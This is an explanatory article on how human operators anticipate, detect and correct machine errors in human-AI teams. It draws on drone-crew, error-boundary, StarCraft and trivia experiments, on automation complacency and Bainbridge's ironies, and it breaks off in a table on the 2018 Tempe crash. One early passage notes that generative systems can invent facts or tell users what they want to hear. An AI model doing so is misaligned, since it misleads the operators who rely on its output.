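# How human operators handle machine errors and limitations in human-AI teams

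## What does it mean for an operator to mediate a machine's errors?

Human-AI teaming research studies people and AI systems that work together on a shared task. Much of the human work in these teams is handling the machine's errors. In a drone crew, for example, a navigator plans the route, a photographer takes pictures of targets on the ground, and an AI pilot flies the aircraft and exchanges text messages with both of them. The navigator sends the altitudes for the next two targets in one message, and the AI pilot misreads it and climbs to the wrong altitude. The photographer notices that the picture will not come out at that height, resends the correct altitude, and tells the navigator to mention only one target per message.

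In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) staged such failures in a simulator. A hidden person played the AI pilot, a setup researchers call a Wizard of Oz study.

The crew is a human-AI team, meaning one or more people and one or more AI systems that depend on each other's work to reach a shared goal. The operator is the person who works most directly with the machine and can direct, correct or override it. Both humans in this crew talk to the pilot, so the photographer was the operator at that moment and the navigator may be the operator a minute later. A machine error is a wrong output or action on a task the machine should be able to handle, such as the wrong altitude in this case. A machine limitation is a task or condition the machine cannot handle reliably, whether or not it has failed yet. For example,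 the pilot's trouble with messages about two targets existed before anyone sent such a message.

Johnson and colleagues also separate autonomy failures from automation failures. In an autonomy failure, the AI teammate misinterprets something or makes a bad decision. An automation failure affects the equipment around the team, such as a display that goes dark or a communication link that drops. The two types of failure need different remedies. For example, an AI pilot that is working properly but has lost its altitude reading needs a crewmate to supply the number, while one that has misinterpreted the situation needs correction.

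*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a consensus study by a committee of the US National Academies for the Air Force Research Laboratory, surveys these problems broadly. The committee set out 57 research objectives, spread over as much as 15 years, to address what it thought remained unknown. It listed several limitations that people would have to manage, including hidden biases, poor perception, the lack of any model of cause and effect, and brittleness, meaning unexpected failure near the edge of the conditions that the designers had in mind.

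The committee wrote before AI agents built on large language models came into wide use. *Unraveling Human–AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that generative systems can handle ambiguous requests that older systems could not, but that they can also create false confidence by inventing facts or telling users what they want to hear. A fluent wrong answer is probably harder for an operator to notice than an aircraft at the wrong altitude.

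### The four parts of the job

Operator mediation is the work of anticipating, detecting and compensating for machine errors, and of telling teammates what to expect from the machine.

The operator must first anticipate errors, which requires a mental model of the machine, a set of working beliefs about what it can do and when it fails. The most useful part of that model is the error boundary, the line between the inputs the machine handles correctly and those it gets wrong. It helps the photographer much more to know that the AI pilot mixes up targets when a message mentions two of them than to know that it is "usually right". For fighter aircraft, *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* gives a longer list of what the pilot must understand: the system's capabilities and limitations, its current mode, what it intends to do next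 and how confident it is.

Detecting means noticing an actual error, preferably while there is still time to act. The photographer noticed the error because the camera provided an independent check on the altitude. Many operators have no such check, and the National Academies committee concluded from some 30 years of research that people have great difficulty monitoring complex automation.

Compensating means getting the task done despite the machine's error or limitation. The operator may correct the machine, take over the task, or rearrange the work so that the weakness matters less. In the experiment behind *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), participants worked with four drones that searched convoy routes for enemy forces. If participants thought a drone had missed a target, they could photograph and classify it by hand. The software didn't help with these manual entries, so participants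 had to do extra work in addition to watching four camera feeds. Compensation also requires someone else who can do the machine's job. The National Academies committee therefore recommended some overlap of roles in long-lived, dispersed teams, so that members can back each other up.

An operator can mediate an error by informing teammates, as the photographer did by warning the navigator, who would otherwise have set off the same error at the next target. A shared mental model is a consistent understanding among team members of how the equipment, the task and their colleagues work. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, note from research on all-human teams that members of good teams pass on information before anyone asks for it. What an operator tells others also affects how far they trust the machine and the operator. Trust spillover is a change in trust in one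 team member caused by the behaviour of another, human or machine. Trust repair refers to words or actions that aim to restore trust after a failure.

This last part of mediation has the least experimental evidence. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 53 experimental papers from before April 2025 and found that 34 of them paired one person with one AI, which left no human teammate to inform.

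"Operator mediation" has no single agreed definition. Researchers study its parts under other names, and each name covers somewhat different ground:

- Backup behaviour is help that one team member gives another who is overloaded or failing. It comes from research on human teams and mostly concerns compensation.
- Supervisory control, as the National Academies define it, has a human set the goals of an automated system, monitor whether it is running normally, diagnose trouble and step in. It covers detection and compensation well but leaves out the operator's colleagues.
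- Trust calibration is the effort to bring people's trust into line with how the machine actually performs. This bears on anticipation, and on informing others, but a person with well-calibrated trust may still have no way to fix anything.

A finding about one of these tasks may not apply to the whole job. For example, a crew can take over from a machine quickly but explain the reason poorly to the next shift.

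### Two things that look similar

This literature also uses "mediator" for an AI that mediates between people. The National Academies committee lists mediator, along with coach and trainer, among the roles an AI system might play, and suggests elsewhere that an AI could clear up miscommunication or warn a team about conflicting goals. In operator mediation, a person mediates between a machine and the rest of the team when the machine causes a problem.

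Formal approval of machine output is closer to mediation. In 18 of the studies in Hughes and Habli's review, the human's role was to accept or reject an AI recommendation and make the final decision. Approval gives the operator one chance to catch an error, but it does not require them to learn beforehand where the machine fails or to warn colleagues afterwards.

Some machines work so fast, or on so many cases, that a human can't approve their actions beforehand and isn't expected to stop an error before it happens. The National Academies call this on-the-loop control. A person who oversees software that blocks network attacks is in roughly this position, but can still learn which attacks the software misjudges, switch it off or change its settings, and tell the people whose legitimate traffic it is likely to block.

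### Results and relations

Mediation affects both team effectiveness and team harmony. Team effectiveness is how well a team does its task and how able it is to keep working as a team. Team harmony means working relations in which members trust each other, share information and settle disagreements without lasting resentment. Harmony is the less settled term, and researchers more often measure related concepts such as cohesion (attraction to the group and commitment to its task) and psychological safety (the shared belief that nobody will be embarrassed or punished for speaking up).

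Lyons and colleagues cite evidence from human teams that cohesion and performance raise each other. Psychological safety should also directly help operators mediate errors, since it is awkward to tell the colleague who chose the machine that it got something wrong.

A contented team may be relying on a faulty machine. If nobody checks the AI pilot's altitudes, nobody argues about them, and the crew learns of the problem when the photographs turn out useless. Lou and colleagues note that AI agents place fewer social and emotional demands on people than human colleagues do and may stay compliant in a conflict, so a team could get along well with a machine that is wrong. Conversely, an operator who keeps interrupting to report errors could improve the results but frustrate everyone. In a milder example, Johnson and colleagues found that one form of training kept trust in the AI pilot steadier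 without making teams perform better than untreated ones.

### Calibrated trust and levels of automation

Johnson and colleagues and the National Academies both follow the engineers John Lee and Katrina See in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust is calibrated when it matches the machine's reliability on the task at hand. Too much trust leads to overreliance, which is accepting output that one should have rejected or checked, while too little leads people to redo the machine's work or stop using it.

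Calibration on the task at hand depends on the error boundary, meaning which cases the machine tends to get wrong, as much as on its overall accuracy. Suppose the AI pilot gets 98 altitudes in 100 right when a message mentions one target, and 60 in 100 when it mentions two. A photographer who expects about 90 in 100 for every message might be close to the overall average, but she would waste effort checking one-target messages and accept too many altitudes from two-target messages.

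How an operator can act on that knowledge depends on the level of automation, which the National Academies define as the amount of control or authority that the machine has over a given task or function. The drone's altitude could work in several ways:

| Who does what | What the operator can do about an error |
|---|---|
| The AI displays the altitude limits and a human sets the altitude | Ignore the bad information |
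| The AI proposes an altitude and a human confirms it | Reject the proposal |
| The AI sets the altitude unless a human objects | Object in time |
| The AI sets the altitude and reports afterwards | Repair the damage, then change the settings |

The level of automation can differ between functions, so the same AI may navigate by itself but need permission to take a picture. The level can also change during the work. In adaptive automation the system changes it, and in adaptable automation the operator does. Adaptable automation therefore gives the operator another way to compensate for the machine's errors. For example, after the AI pilot misreads two messages, the crew can restrict it to proposing altitudes instead of setting them. Studies comparing the two have generally favoured adaptable automation, according to a review cited by the National Academies committee, though the research is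 limited and a busy operator may have no time to change the level.

Some researchers reject these scales, arguing that they lack a scientific basis, freeze the division of labour, and treat humans and machines as interchangeable parts. Defenders answer that levels need not stay fixed and that designers must decide who controls what in any case. The defenders have the stronger case on one practical point, because the level of automation does predict how people cope with failure. More automation tends to improve performance when it works and to make failures harder to recover from. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, also found this in a simulated air traffic control task. When the automation missed a conflict between aircraft, participants with the lower degree of automation resolved it faster. But a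 high level also frees the operator to look after more machines at once. That number, called fan-out, is a large part of why organisations want high levels.

### Teammate or tool?

Researchers disagree about whether a machine can be a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers should drop the teammate metaphor because it will mislead and disappoint users. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves human goals and people stay in control.

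The National Academies committee agreed that the objection to calling AI a teammate had merit and that current AI fell well short of a good teammate, but it kept the metaphor. It reasoned that a soldier's helmet or map is a tool because it has no role of its own that others must coordinate with. An AI system with some autonomy and a distinct role does require coordination, and requires more as its abilities grow. The committee also saw no reason why every team member should be human, since soldiers have long worked with animals. It denied that "teammate" implies equal ability, responsibility or authority.

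Lyons and colleagues use the example of a pilot, who treats an autopilot as part of the aircraft's controls, much like the buttons in a lift, and can easily verify what it does. The same pilot would hesitate to go into danger with an autonomous drone in place of a human wingman, because the pilot must now judge whether it will help when needed. Lou and colleagues go further and describe recent AI agents as active collaborators that people waste by treating them as static tools.

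Hughes and Habli's review suggests that the label "human-AI team" is looser than its defenders imply. They calculate that 25 of the studies they examined (46%) would no longer count if the AI had to be more than a tool and have abilities of its own to contribute. Those include every study in their largest group, in which one AI assists one person who makes the final decision. They also ask whether it helps to apply a framework for human teams to computers, since a generous enough reading could apply it to a calculator.

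The two sides are partly addressing different questions. The committee shows that a machine can meet a functional definition of a team member. Shneiderman worries about how the term affects users, which no definition can settle. The evidence on users is mixed. In a survey that Lyons and colleagues describe, about a third of workers who used technology they considered intelligent called it a teammate. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review of the field, reports that people tend to see AI as a subordinate. So inflated expectations may be a risk for a sizeable minority of users rather than for users in general.

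The choice of view changes the operator's daily work. If the machine is a tool, an error is a malfunction. The operator must know the tool, inspect its output and stop using it when it fails, while the designer must disclose its limits. If the machine is a teammate, some errors are failures of coordination, and the operator must also keep it informed, word messages so that it can use them, and keep working with it through a misunderstanding. The machine should report its uncertainty, and the operator must judge how much to trust those reports. Neither view relieves the operator of responsibility. The committee wanted humans, in general, to keep authority over the AI, and Lou and colleagues, though enthusiastic about AI collaborators, accept that an AI cannot be fully responsible for its decisions.

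## What must an operator know about where a machine fails?

Whether the machine counts as a tool or a teammate, the operator has to decide case by case whether to use its output. For example, a doctor using a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital must judge whether to believe its prediction for each patient.

The error boundary would tell her. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, define it as a function that marks each of the machine's outputs as correct or incorrect:

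f(x, h(x)) → {true, false}

Here x is the input, such as a patient's record, and h(x) is what the machine recommends for it. (The better-known decision boundary is something else. It separates the patients the program expects back from those it doesn't.) The operator's mental model is a second function, which marks each input "trust" or "do not trust":

m(x′) → {trust, do not trust}

An operator with an ideal mental model trusts the machine exactly when it is right. When the mental model is wrong, the operator either accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one and redoes the work. Bansal and colleagues treat trust as a yes-or-no decision for simplicity, and note that a fuller model could give a probability and take the machine's stated confidence into account.

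The mark on x′ shows that it includes only the features of the case that the operator can see. The doctor may know that a patient skips his medication, which the record leaves out, while the program may use test results that she hasn't read. The program may then be right about one patient and wrong about another who looks the same to her. No rule based on what she can observe will separate the two, so even a perfect learner would fall short of the ideal.

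### Which boundaries people can learn

Bansal and colleagues built a game to find out which error boundaries people can learn from experience. Paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk watched objects pass along an assembly line and decided whether each was defective. For each object, the worker could accept a recommendation from a simulated assistant called Marvin or press a "compute" button that always produced the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The worker saw the result after each choice.

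The researchers generated the right answers at random, so nobody could learn to recognise a defect. The only way to make money was to learn where Marvin failed. Accepting Marvin's answer made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right, because at exactly 80% four gains of 4 cents cancel one loss of 16 cents.

On average, workers got closer to the best possible score as they played, and one worker's record shows how. Her AI partner, Marvin, failed on small circles of any colour. After an early loss she stopped trusting it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones and learned to override those too. She slipped once more on a small red circle before she settled on the right rule, and she made most of her mistakes before round 45. Her first rule was too narrow. Other people adopt one that is too broad, distrusting every small shape after a few failures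 on circles, and so reject good recommendations.

The form of the boundary made a large difference. Workers scored higher when Marvin's failures followed one rule, such as "red and square", than when they followed two, such as "red and square, or small and circular". Scores also generally fell as the objects gained more visible features, because there were more possible rules to consider. However, adding a feature to a single rule raised scores, and Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific. A second, unrelated kind of failure seems to be harder to learn than a longer description of the first.

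The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. In three versions, Marvin failed only when the rule applied, and did so 100%, 85% or 70% of the time. The share of workers who made the best choice rose over time in all three, but more slowly when the errors were less regular. In a fourth version, Marvin failed 85% of the time when the rule applied and 15% of the time when it didn't, and the share making the best choice stayed near 50%.

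Some of that failure may come from the payoffs. When Marvin is right 85% of the time, accepting earns an average of only 1 cent per object, compared with 4 cents when it is always right, so a worker who stopped using Marvin altogether lost very little. The experiment also had only 25 workers per condition, and the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't trying. That probably removed some who tried and couldn't learn, so the results may overstate people's ability.

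Bansal and colleagues conclude that developers choosing between two equally accurate models should pick the one with simpler and more regular errors, and should sometimes give up a little accuracy to get such a model. This seems right wherever a person has to catch the errors, though developers would need a way to measure regularity using features the operator can see.

### How well people learn in less artificial tasks

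Marvin's workers had a few visible features and instant feedback. Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity*, used a task that people do for its own sake. In the online game Stall Catchers, volunteers watch clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and mark each vessel as flowing or stalled, which helps researchers who study Alzheimer's disease. The experiment gave 58 existing players a simulated assistant that was right on 75% of clips. Each set of 40 clips therefore contained ten wrong recommendations, and the researchers varied what kind they were:

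| Assistant | Stalls it missed | Flowing vessels it called stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5 | 5 |
| Misses stalls | 9 | 1 |
| Raises false alarms | 1 | 9 |

Players worked through one set of clips with the right answer shown after each, then another set without answers. Afterwards, 72% said they did not know or were unsure what types of errors the assistant made. Two of the assistants made more errors on one kind of vessel, stalled or flowing, than on the other. Of the 33 players who had one of these two and answered a more specific question about its errors, 21 thought it made equal numbers on both kinds, and only nine correctly said which kind had more.

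The players saw a weaker pattern than nine to one because they could sort clips only by what the assistant recommended, not by the true answer, which they were trying to work out. The false-alarm assistant called 28 of the 40 clips stalled and was wrong on nine of those, or 32%. It called the other 12 flowing and was wrong on one, or 8%. So a player could meet errors after either recommendation, much as Marvin's workers did in the version that they failed to learn.

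Players nevertheless rejected many wrong recommendations, because they knew something about blood vessels. Working alone, they identified flowing vessels better than stalled ones. They accepted only about a third of the errors from the assistant that called flowing vessels stalled, but about half of the errors from the assistant that missed stalls. More skilled players also rejected more errors. The nine best, who were right on 88% of clips without help, accepted a fifth of the wrong recommendations, while the 16 weakest accepted nearly two thirds.

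An operator can catch errors by knowing the machine or by knowing the task. The Marvin game deliberately prevented players from using knowledge of the task. An operator who is better than the machine at the cases it gets wrong can manage with a poor mental model of it, as Stall Catchers players partly did. An operator who relies on the machine because she can't do the task well herself has a much greater need to know where it fails, but is probably less able to find out, since she can't tell which outputs are wrong unless someone else supplies the correct answers.

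Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, measured people's expectations. In January 2023 they had 203 online workers answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of a partner, either another person or an AI system. The AI partners were language models much weaker than current ones, and the researchers chose models whose accuracy on each topic was close to that of the human partners. Two thirds of the participants then saw the real scores.

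Participants without this feedback expected an AI partner to beat them by an average of 3.0 questions out of 12, and a human partner by 0.8. Feedback reduced the gap, but after all 16 sets participants still rated the stronger AI partners about 0.6 questions higher than equally accurate people.

To see whether participants noticed particular strengths and weaknesses, Kelly and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats a score as the result of the test-taker's ability minus the difficulty of the questions, with some noise:

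score = f(ability − difficulty)

The researchers applied this model to the scores that participants *expected* their partner to get. One version gave each partner a single ability, and another gave it a separate ability for each of the four topics. The four-ability version better predicted participants' estimates for the last four sets, so people did form a picture of which topics the machine was good and bad at.

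Participants expected an AI's ability on one topic to match its ability on others much more than they expected this of a person, although the real pattern was similar for both. After the first round with the weaker AI partners, they lowered their estimates on all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their estimates were already too low. They made most of their adjustments in the first four to six sets, and their estimates for individual topics were still wrong at the end.

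An operator with this habit treats one failure as evidence about everything the machine does. For example, after the AI pilot misread a two-target message, the drone crew's photographer would start checking single-target altitudes too. Trivia is very different from a drone crew's work, and workers on a short online job have less reason to study their partner than an operator who will use the same machine for years. But the online workers also got accurate feedback after every set, which many operators never get.

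### A planted fault that people learned to avoid

A study in the strategy game StarCraft II, reported in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021), had a better outcome. It was part of a research programme on explainable AI run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Participants with 50 to 100 hours of experience in the game could either command all their units or hand some to an AI helper, which the researchers had trained by trial and error and deliberately given faults. For example, when there was an enemy in the bottom left quarter of the map and the player had an odd number of marines, the helper's units stopped attacking and walked towards the enemy. Overall, the helper performed badly in about a third of the waves of attackers.

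Once participants understood the fault, they switched the helper off at the right moments. They also used their own units to draw enemies out of the bottom left quarter, so that the fault never occurred. A good mental model therefore lets an operator change the situation before an error occurs, which takes less effort than correcting the error or taking over the task.

But participants had help working out the fault. They improved after using software that replayed earlier games and showed which factors had led to each of the helper's actions. An experimenter walked them through it, and they read the explanations aloud and reflected on their meaning. Druce and colleagues found no significant improvement in mental models or performance before this teaching.

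The planted rule had only two conditions, like the simple rules that Marvin's workers learned unaided. The difference probably comes from how much else people had to track. A StarCraft player watches the positions, health and numbers of units at once and has little reason to wonder whether the number of marines is odd. Marvin's workers saw one object at a time, with a handful of features, and knew that the goal of the game was to find the rule.

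Existing beliefs also made the helper's failures harder to understand. Some participants saw a few bad failures, concluded that the helper was terrible and were reluctant to use it again. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because they thought no human player would fail like that. Many described the helper in human terms, for example as scared of big enemies, when it was following a much simpler pattern, such as attacking whatever was nearest.

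Some machines may have no simple rule for where they fail. Earlier in the same programme, Druce and colleagues trained an agent to play Amidar, an arcade game in which the player paints a board while dodging enemies. It played about as well as a person and seemed to dodge cleverly. But when the researchers marked some patches of the board as already painted, or removed the enemies, its score collapsed, even though neither change made the game harder. They concluded that the agent had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had not learned a general way to choose moves in others. An operator can learn that such a machine is unreliable in unfamiliar conditions, but there is no neat list of those conditions to learn. All the training methods the researchers tested had this problem to some degree, though the one used for this agent, a 2010s technique called DQN, was more prone to it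 than a newer one.

### The uneven abilities of language models

The problem is different for large language models because they are used for so many kinds of task. Researchers call their abilities a "jagged frontier", meaning that a model may fail at tasks people find easy but succeed at ones they find hard. The standard example is a model that could summarise long documents but miscounted the letters in a common word. Newer models no longer make many of these mistakes, but that gives an operator little help in predicting the next one.

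If people judge a machine as they would judge a person, an error on an easy task should alarm them more than an error on a hard one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 577 US adults. Participants first watched an AI tool try to draw ten diagrams from written prompts. The researchers arranged for each participant to see one, three or five failures, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones.

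Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The researchers drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid that price and wrote a prompt for the tool. Under these rules, people do best by bidding what the chance is worth to them, so the bid is a fair measure of how willing they are to rely on the tool.

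More errors led to lower bids, which averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. The difficulty of the failed tasks made little difference. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a gap small enough to be due to chance.

Participants' bids fell by 6 cents, less than the error rates alone would suggest. A tool that succeeds nine times in ten is worth 45 cents per attempt, and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25, a difference of 20 cents. The smaller drop may not be a mistake, because participants had watched the tool work from somebody else's prompts and now had to write their own, which gave them another reason to doubt success even with a good tool.

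Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy tasks to do more damage than errors on hard ones, partly because Raux and Dreyfuss found in 2025 that people gave lower estimates of an AI's accuracy after it failed at something easy. In the questionnaire Anthis and colleagues ran, errors on easy diagrams lowered ratings of how useful AI would be more than errors on hard diagrams did. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid less after five easy errors than after five hard ones. So easy-task errors may well lower people's opinion of a tool, at least among those with little exposure to AI, without changing what most people will pay to use it.

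The experiment measures how much people rely on the tool, but an operator also needs to know when to rely on it. Someone who has learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid little for simple ones and more for complex ones, and someone who has learned the opposite should do the reverse. Both could have the same average bid as someone who has learned only how many errors the tool makes. The average bids therefore can't show whether anyone learned which diagrams the tool fails on.

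People who see how a model does on one task often can't use that to predict how it will do on a different one, according to a 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues that Anthis and colleagues cite. Anthis and colleagues propose that future experiments vary how easy the error pattern is to notice, and they expect hidden patterns to reduce reliance more than surprising ones. They give the calculator as an example of a machine that is nothing like a person but causes no trouble, because everyone knows what it can do. *Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 conference paper, notes that little earlier research compared different patterns of AI errors. The Marvin results therefore offer a reasonable guess about which failures operators can learn in language models, but they come from a much simpler machine.

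### Why knowledge expires when the machine changes

An update to the machine can make an operator's knowledge of where it fails out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program that predicts readmissions with 95% accuracy. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a new version that is more accurate overall, at 98%, but makes its errors on elderly patients. Because the doctor still trusts the program on these patients, she now makes mistakes that she did not make before.

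In one experiment, workers labelled 150 objects with help from a machine called Marvin, whose accuracy rose from 80% to 85% after the 75th object. For one group, the update only removed errors, and scores rose. If Marvin had failed on all blue squares, for example, it now failed only on small blue squares, so a worker who still distrusted every blue square was safe. For another group, the update introduced errors where Marvin had been reliable. These workers scored lower than workers whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn where it failed and lost points as they discovered the new errors.

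Bansal and colleagues propose a compatibility score to measure how far an update preserves what users have learned. Of the cases that the old version got right, it is the share that the new version also gets right:

C = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version got right)

Suppose the old version is right on 80 of 100 cases. The operator has learned exactly which 80, accepts the machine's answer on those and does the other 20 by hand without error. The new version is right on 90 cases, but its 10 errors all fall among the 80 where she trusts the machine. Both versions are right on 70 cases, so the score is 70 ÷ 80 = 0.875.

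If she keeps her old habits, she now accepts 10 wrong answers where she used to accept none. She also goes on doing 20 cases by hand that the machine could have handled. The team's final decisions fall from 100 right to 90, although the machine makes half as many errors as before. Marvin's payoffs (4 cents for a correct answer accepted, minus 16 for a wrong one, nothing for work by hand) show the cost, and show what would have happened if the 10 errors had fallen elsewhere:

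| Situation | Compatibility score | Wrong final decisions | Earnings per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, operator knows its boundary | – | 0 | $3.20 |
| New version, errors among the trusted 80, old habits | 0.875 | 10 | $1.20 |
| New version, errors among the other 20, old habits | 1 | 0 | $3.20 |
| New version, errors among the trusted 80, operator has relearned | 0.875 | 0 | $3.60 |

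A score of 0.875 is the lowest that a 90% accurate update could get here, though it may sound high. The new version makes only 10 errors, so it can fail on at most 10 of the 80 cases that the old version got right. To interpret a compatibility score, one has to know the lowest value that the new version's accuracy allows. The last row shows that even a poorly compatible update can be worth having once the operator has learned the new boundary. Whether it is worthwhile overall depends on how long that learning takes and how much harm the errors do in the meantime.

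The score counts every case that the old version got right, although only the cases where an operator trusted the machine matter for that operator. Bansal and colleagues use this broader measure because developers with thousands of users usually can't track what each user has learned.

In their tests, ordinary retraining gave poor compatibility. They trained models to predict repeat offending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The second version was always more accurate overall, but the compatibility scores ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. At the lowest score, the new version got wrong 60% of the cases the old version had got right. Many routine updates are smaller than this, so these figures may exaggerate the usual problem.

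Developers can reduce the damage by changing what they penalise in training. A model normally learns by minimising a loss L, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. Bansal and colleagues add a second term:

new loss = L + λ × D

D is the same kind of penalty, counted only on examples the old version got right, and λ is its weight. A larger λ discourages new errors more strongly but leaves less room for the model to improve elsewhere. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility with almost no loss of accuracy, but further gains in compatibility reduced accuracy more. Where new errors remain, the developer can at least tell operators which cases they affect, for instance with the short written descriptions of a system's behaviour that *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes.

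## Why do operators miss machine errors?

An operator may know which cases a machine tends to get wrong and still miss an error. This becomes more likely as the machine improves, because the operator sees fewer failures, watches it less closely, loses track of what it is doing and gets out of practice at the task.

### How reliability weakens detection

The more accurate a machine is, the fewer chances its operator has to learn how it fails. Suppose a nurse reviews 50 patients a shift with a program that flags those who are getting worse. If the program is wrong about 5% of patients, she encounters two or three errors a shift. If it is wrong about 0.1%, she encounters one every 20 shifts. If she has to see ten errors before she can tell what kind of patient the program gets wrong, that takes four shifts with the less accurate program and 200 with the more accurate one, and by then the developer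 may have replaced it with a new version.

Operators may also miss errors because of automation complacency, which is inadequate monitoring of an automated system, typically because the system seldom fails. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed the research on complacency in its 2019 report on a fatal crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Researchers had found complacency in simulated industrial monitoring, in air traffic control and in aviation crashes. It was weaker in simple tasks, and people were worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely failed.

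Checking less is partly a sensible response to a good machine, although "complacency" sounds like a criticism of the operator. If each check takes the nurse a minute and she never misses an error, she spends 20 minutes on every error she finds in the weaker program. With the better program she spends almost 17 hours on each one, which few hospitals would want.

Her attention therefore goes to other work. The National Academies committee calls this the multitasking effect. Organisations often automate a task precisely so that people can do something else, and the other tasks then draw people away from watching the automation. (An operator with many machines has the same problem several times over.)

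Someone who looks away for long enough loses situation awareness, their grasp of what is happening in the task, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A pilot who flies by hand maintains it partly by making corrections, each of which gives new information about the aircraft. A pilot who only monitors an autopilot gets less of this information. Researchers describe such a person as "out of the loop". The committee attributes out-of-the-loop problems to poor monitoring, misjudged trust, machines that give little feedback, and people's lower engagement when the machine does more of the work.

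According to the committee, people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their vision. An error by a reliable machine can easily be all four. A clearer display of what the machine is doing helps only once the operator looks at it. Intermediate levels of automation keep people better informed than full automation does, but generally not well enough to solve the problem.

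Finally, the operator loses skill. Bainbridge (1983), a British psychologist who studied industrial process control, noted that automation leaves the operator to monitor the system and, when it goes wrong, to take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill, and diagnosing the fault requires cognitive skill. Physical skills fade without use, especially the sense of how strongly and when to act, she wrote in a passage quoted in the Inner Airmanship blog post *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018). A formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may overcorrect and set the process swinging back and forth.

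Skill loss probably makes errors harder to notice as well as harder to fix. An operator who no longer does the task by hand gradually loses the knowledge needed to recognize a wrong output. In the Stall Catchers game, more skilled players rejected more of the assistant's wrong recommendations. The National Academies committee cites evidence that people keep their skills better when they do some of an otherwise automated task by hand.

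### The ironies, the lumberjack and the conundrum

The first irony in Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation", as *The ironies of human factors* (2025) summarises it, is that a more advanced control system makes the human operator's contribution more crucial. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave people the tasks that nobody has worked out how to automate, often with little support. When an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process, so the job calls for unusual actions and more skill than routine control. Designers' own mistakes can also cause major problems.

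In a 2018 review that shares the main title of Bainbridge's paper, *Ironies of Automation*, Barry Strauch traces these ironies to the fact that any system can fail. Removing the operator from the controls does not remove human error from the operation. Strauch also notes that Bainbridge made her case in less than three pages of text. Much of the experimental evidence for her argument came later.

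Some of that evidence concerns the trade-off Griffiths and colleagues found in air traffic control, where more automation made failures harder to recover from. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because a taller tree falls harder. In a 2014 review that the National Academies committee quotes, Onnasch and colleagues attribute the effect to people's growing dependence on the automation.

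The engineer Mica Endsley argued in 2017 that as automation becomes more extensive and more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to know what they need to know and to be able to take over. She called this the "automation conundrum". Her claim is broader than the lumberjack effect because it covers how well the machine does the task as well as how much of it the machine does, so even a developer who only fixes bugs could weaken the operator's oversight. The findings on rare failures support the part of her claim about reliability.

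Critics' objection to the scales that rank levels of automation also applies to the lumberjack effect, because "more automation" means little without an agreed way to measure it. An experiment that compares two particular designs does not need a universal scale, but the objection is stronger against using those experiments to predict how people will cope with a quite different machine. Much of the work the committee summarises used simulated tasks, and a laboratory session is too short to show what happens to an operator's skill over years.

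*The ironies of human factors* raises a different objection: specialists tend to treat variation in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, even though few of their own solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. This helps correct the literature's focus on missed errors. Researchers who plant failures in an experiment can count every one the operator misses, but many of the problems that operators handle at work leave no record. The objection doesn't contradict the finding that people monitor reliable machines badly, because even an adaptable operator has to notice a problem before responding to it.

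The conundrum does not imply that better automation makes the whole operation less safe. The US Air Force has a system that takes control of a fighter that is about to hit the ground. The National Academies committee notes that the system has saved lives but may increase the risk of complacency.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an automated test vehicle struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with one operator in the driver's seat to monitor the road and take over in an emergency. The NTSB reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and from a camera that filmed the operator:

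| Seconds before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Driving at about 44 mph | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian; software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
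| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around her | Looking down |
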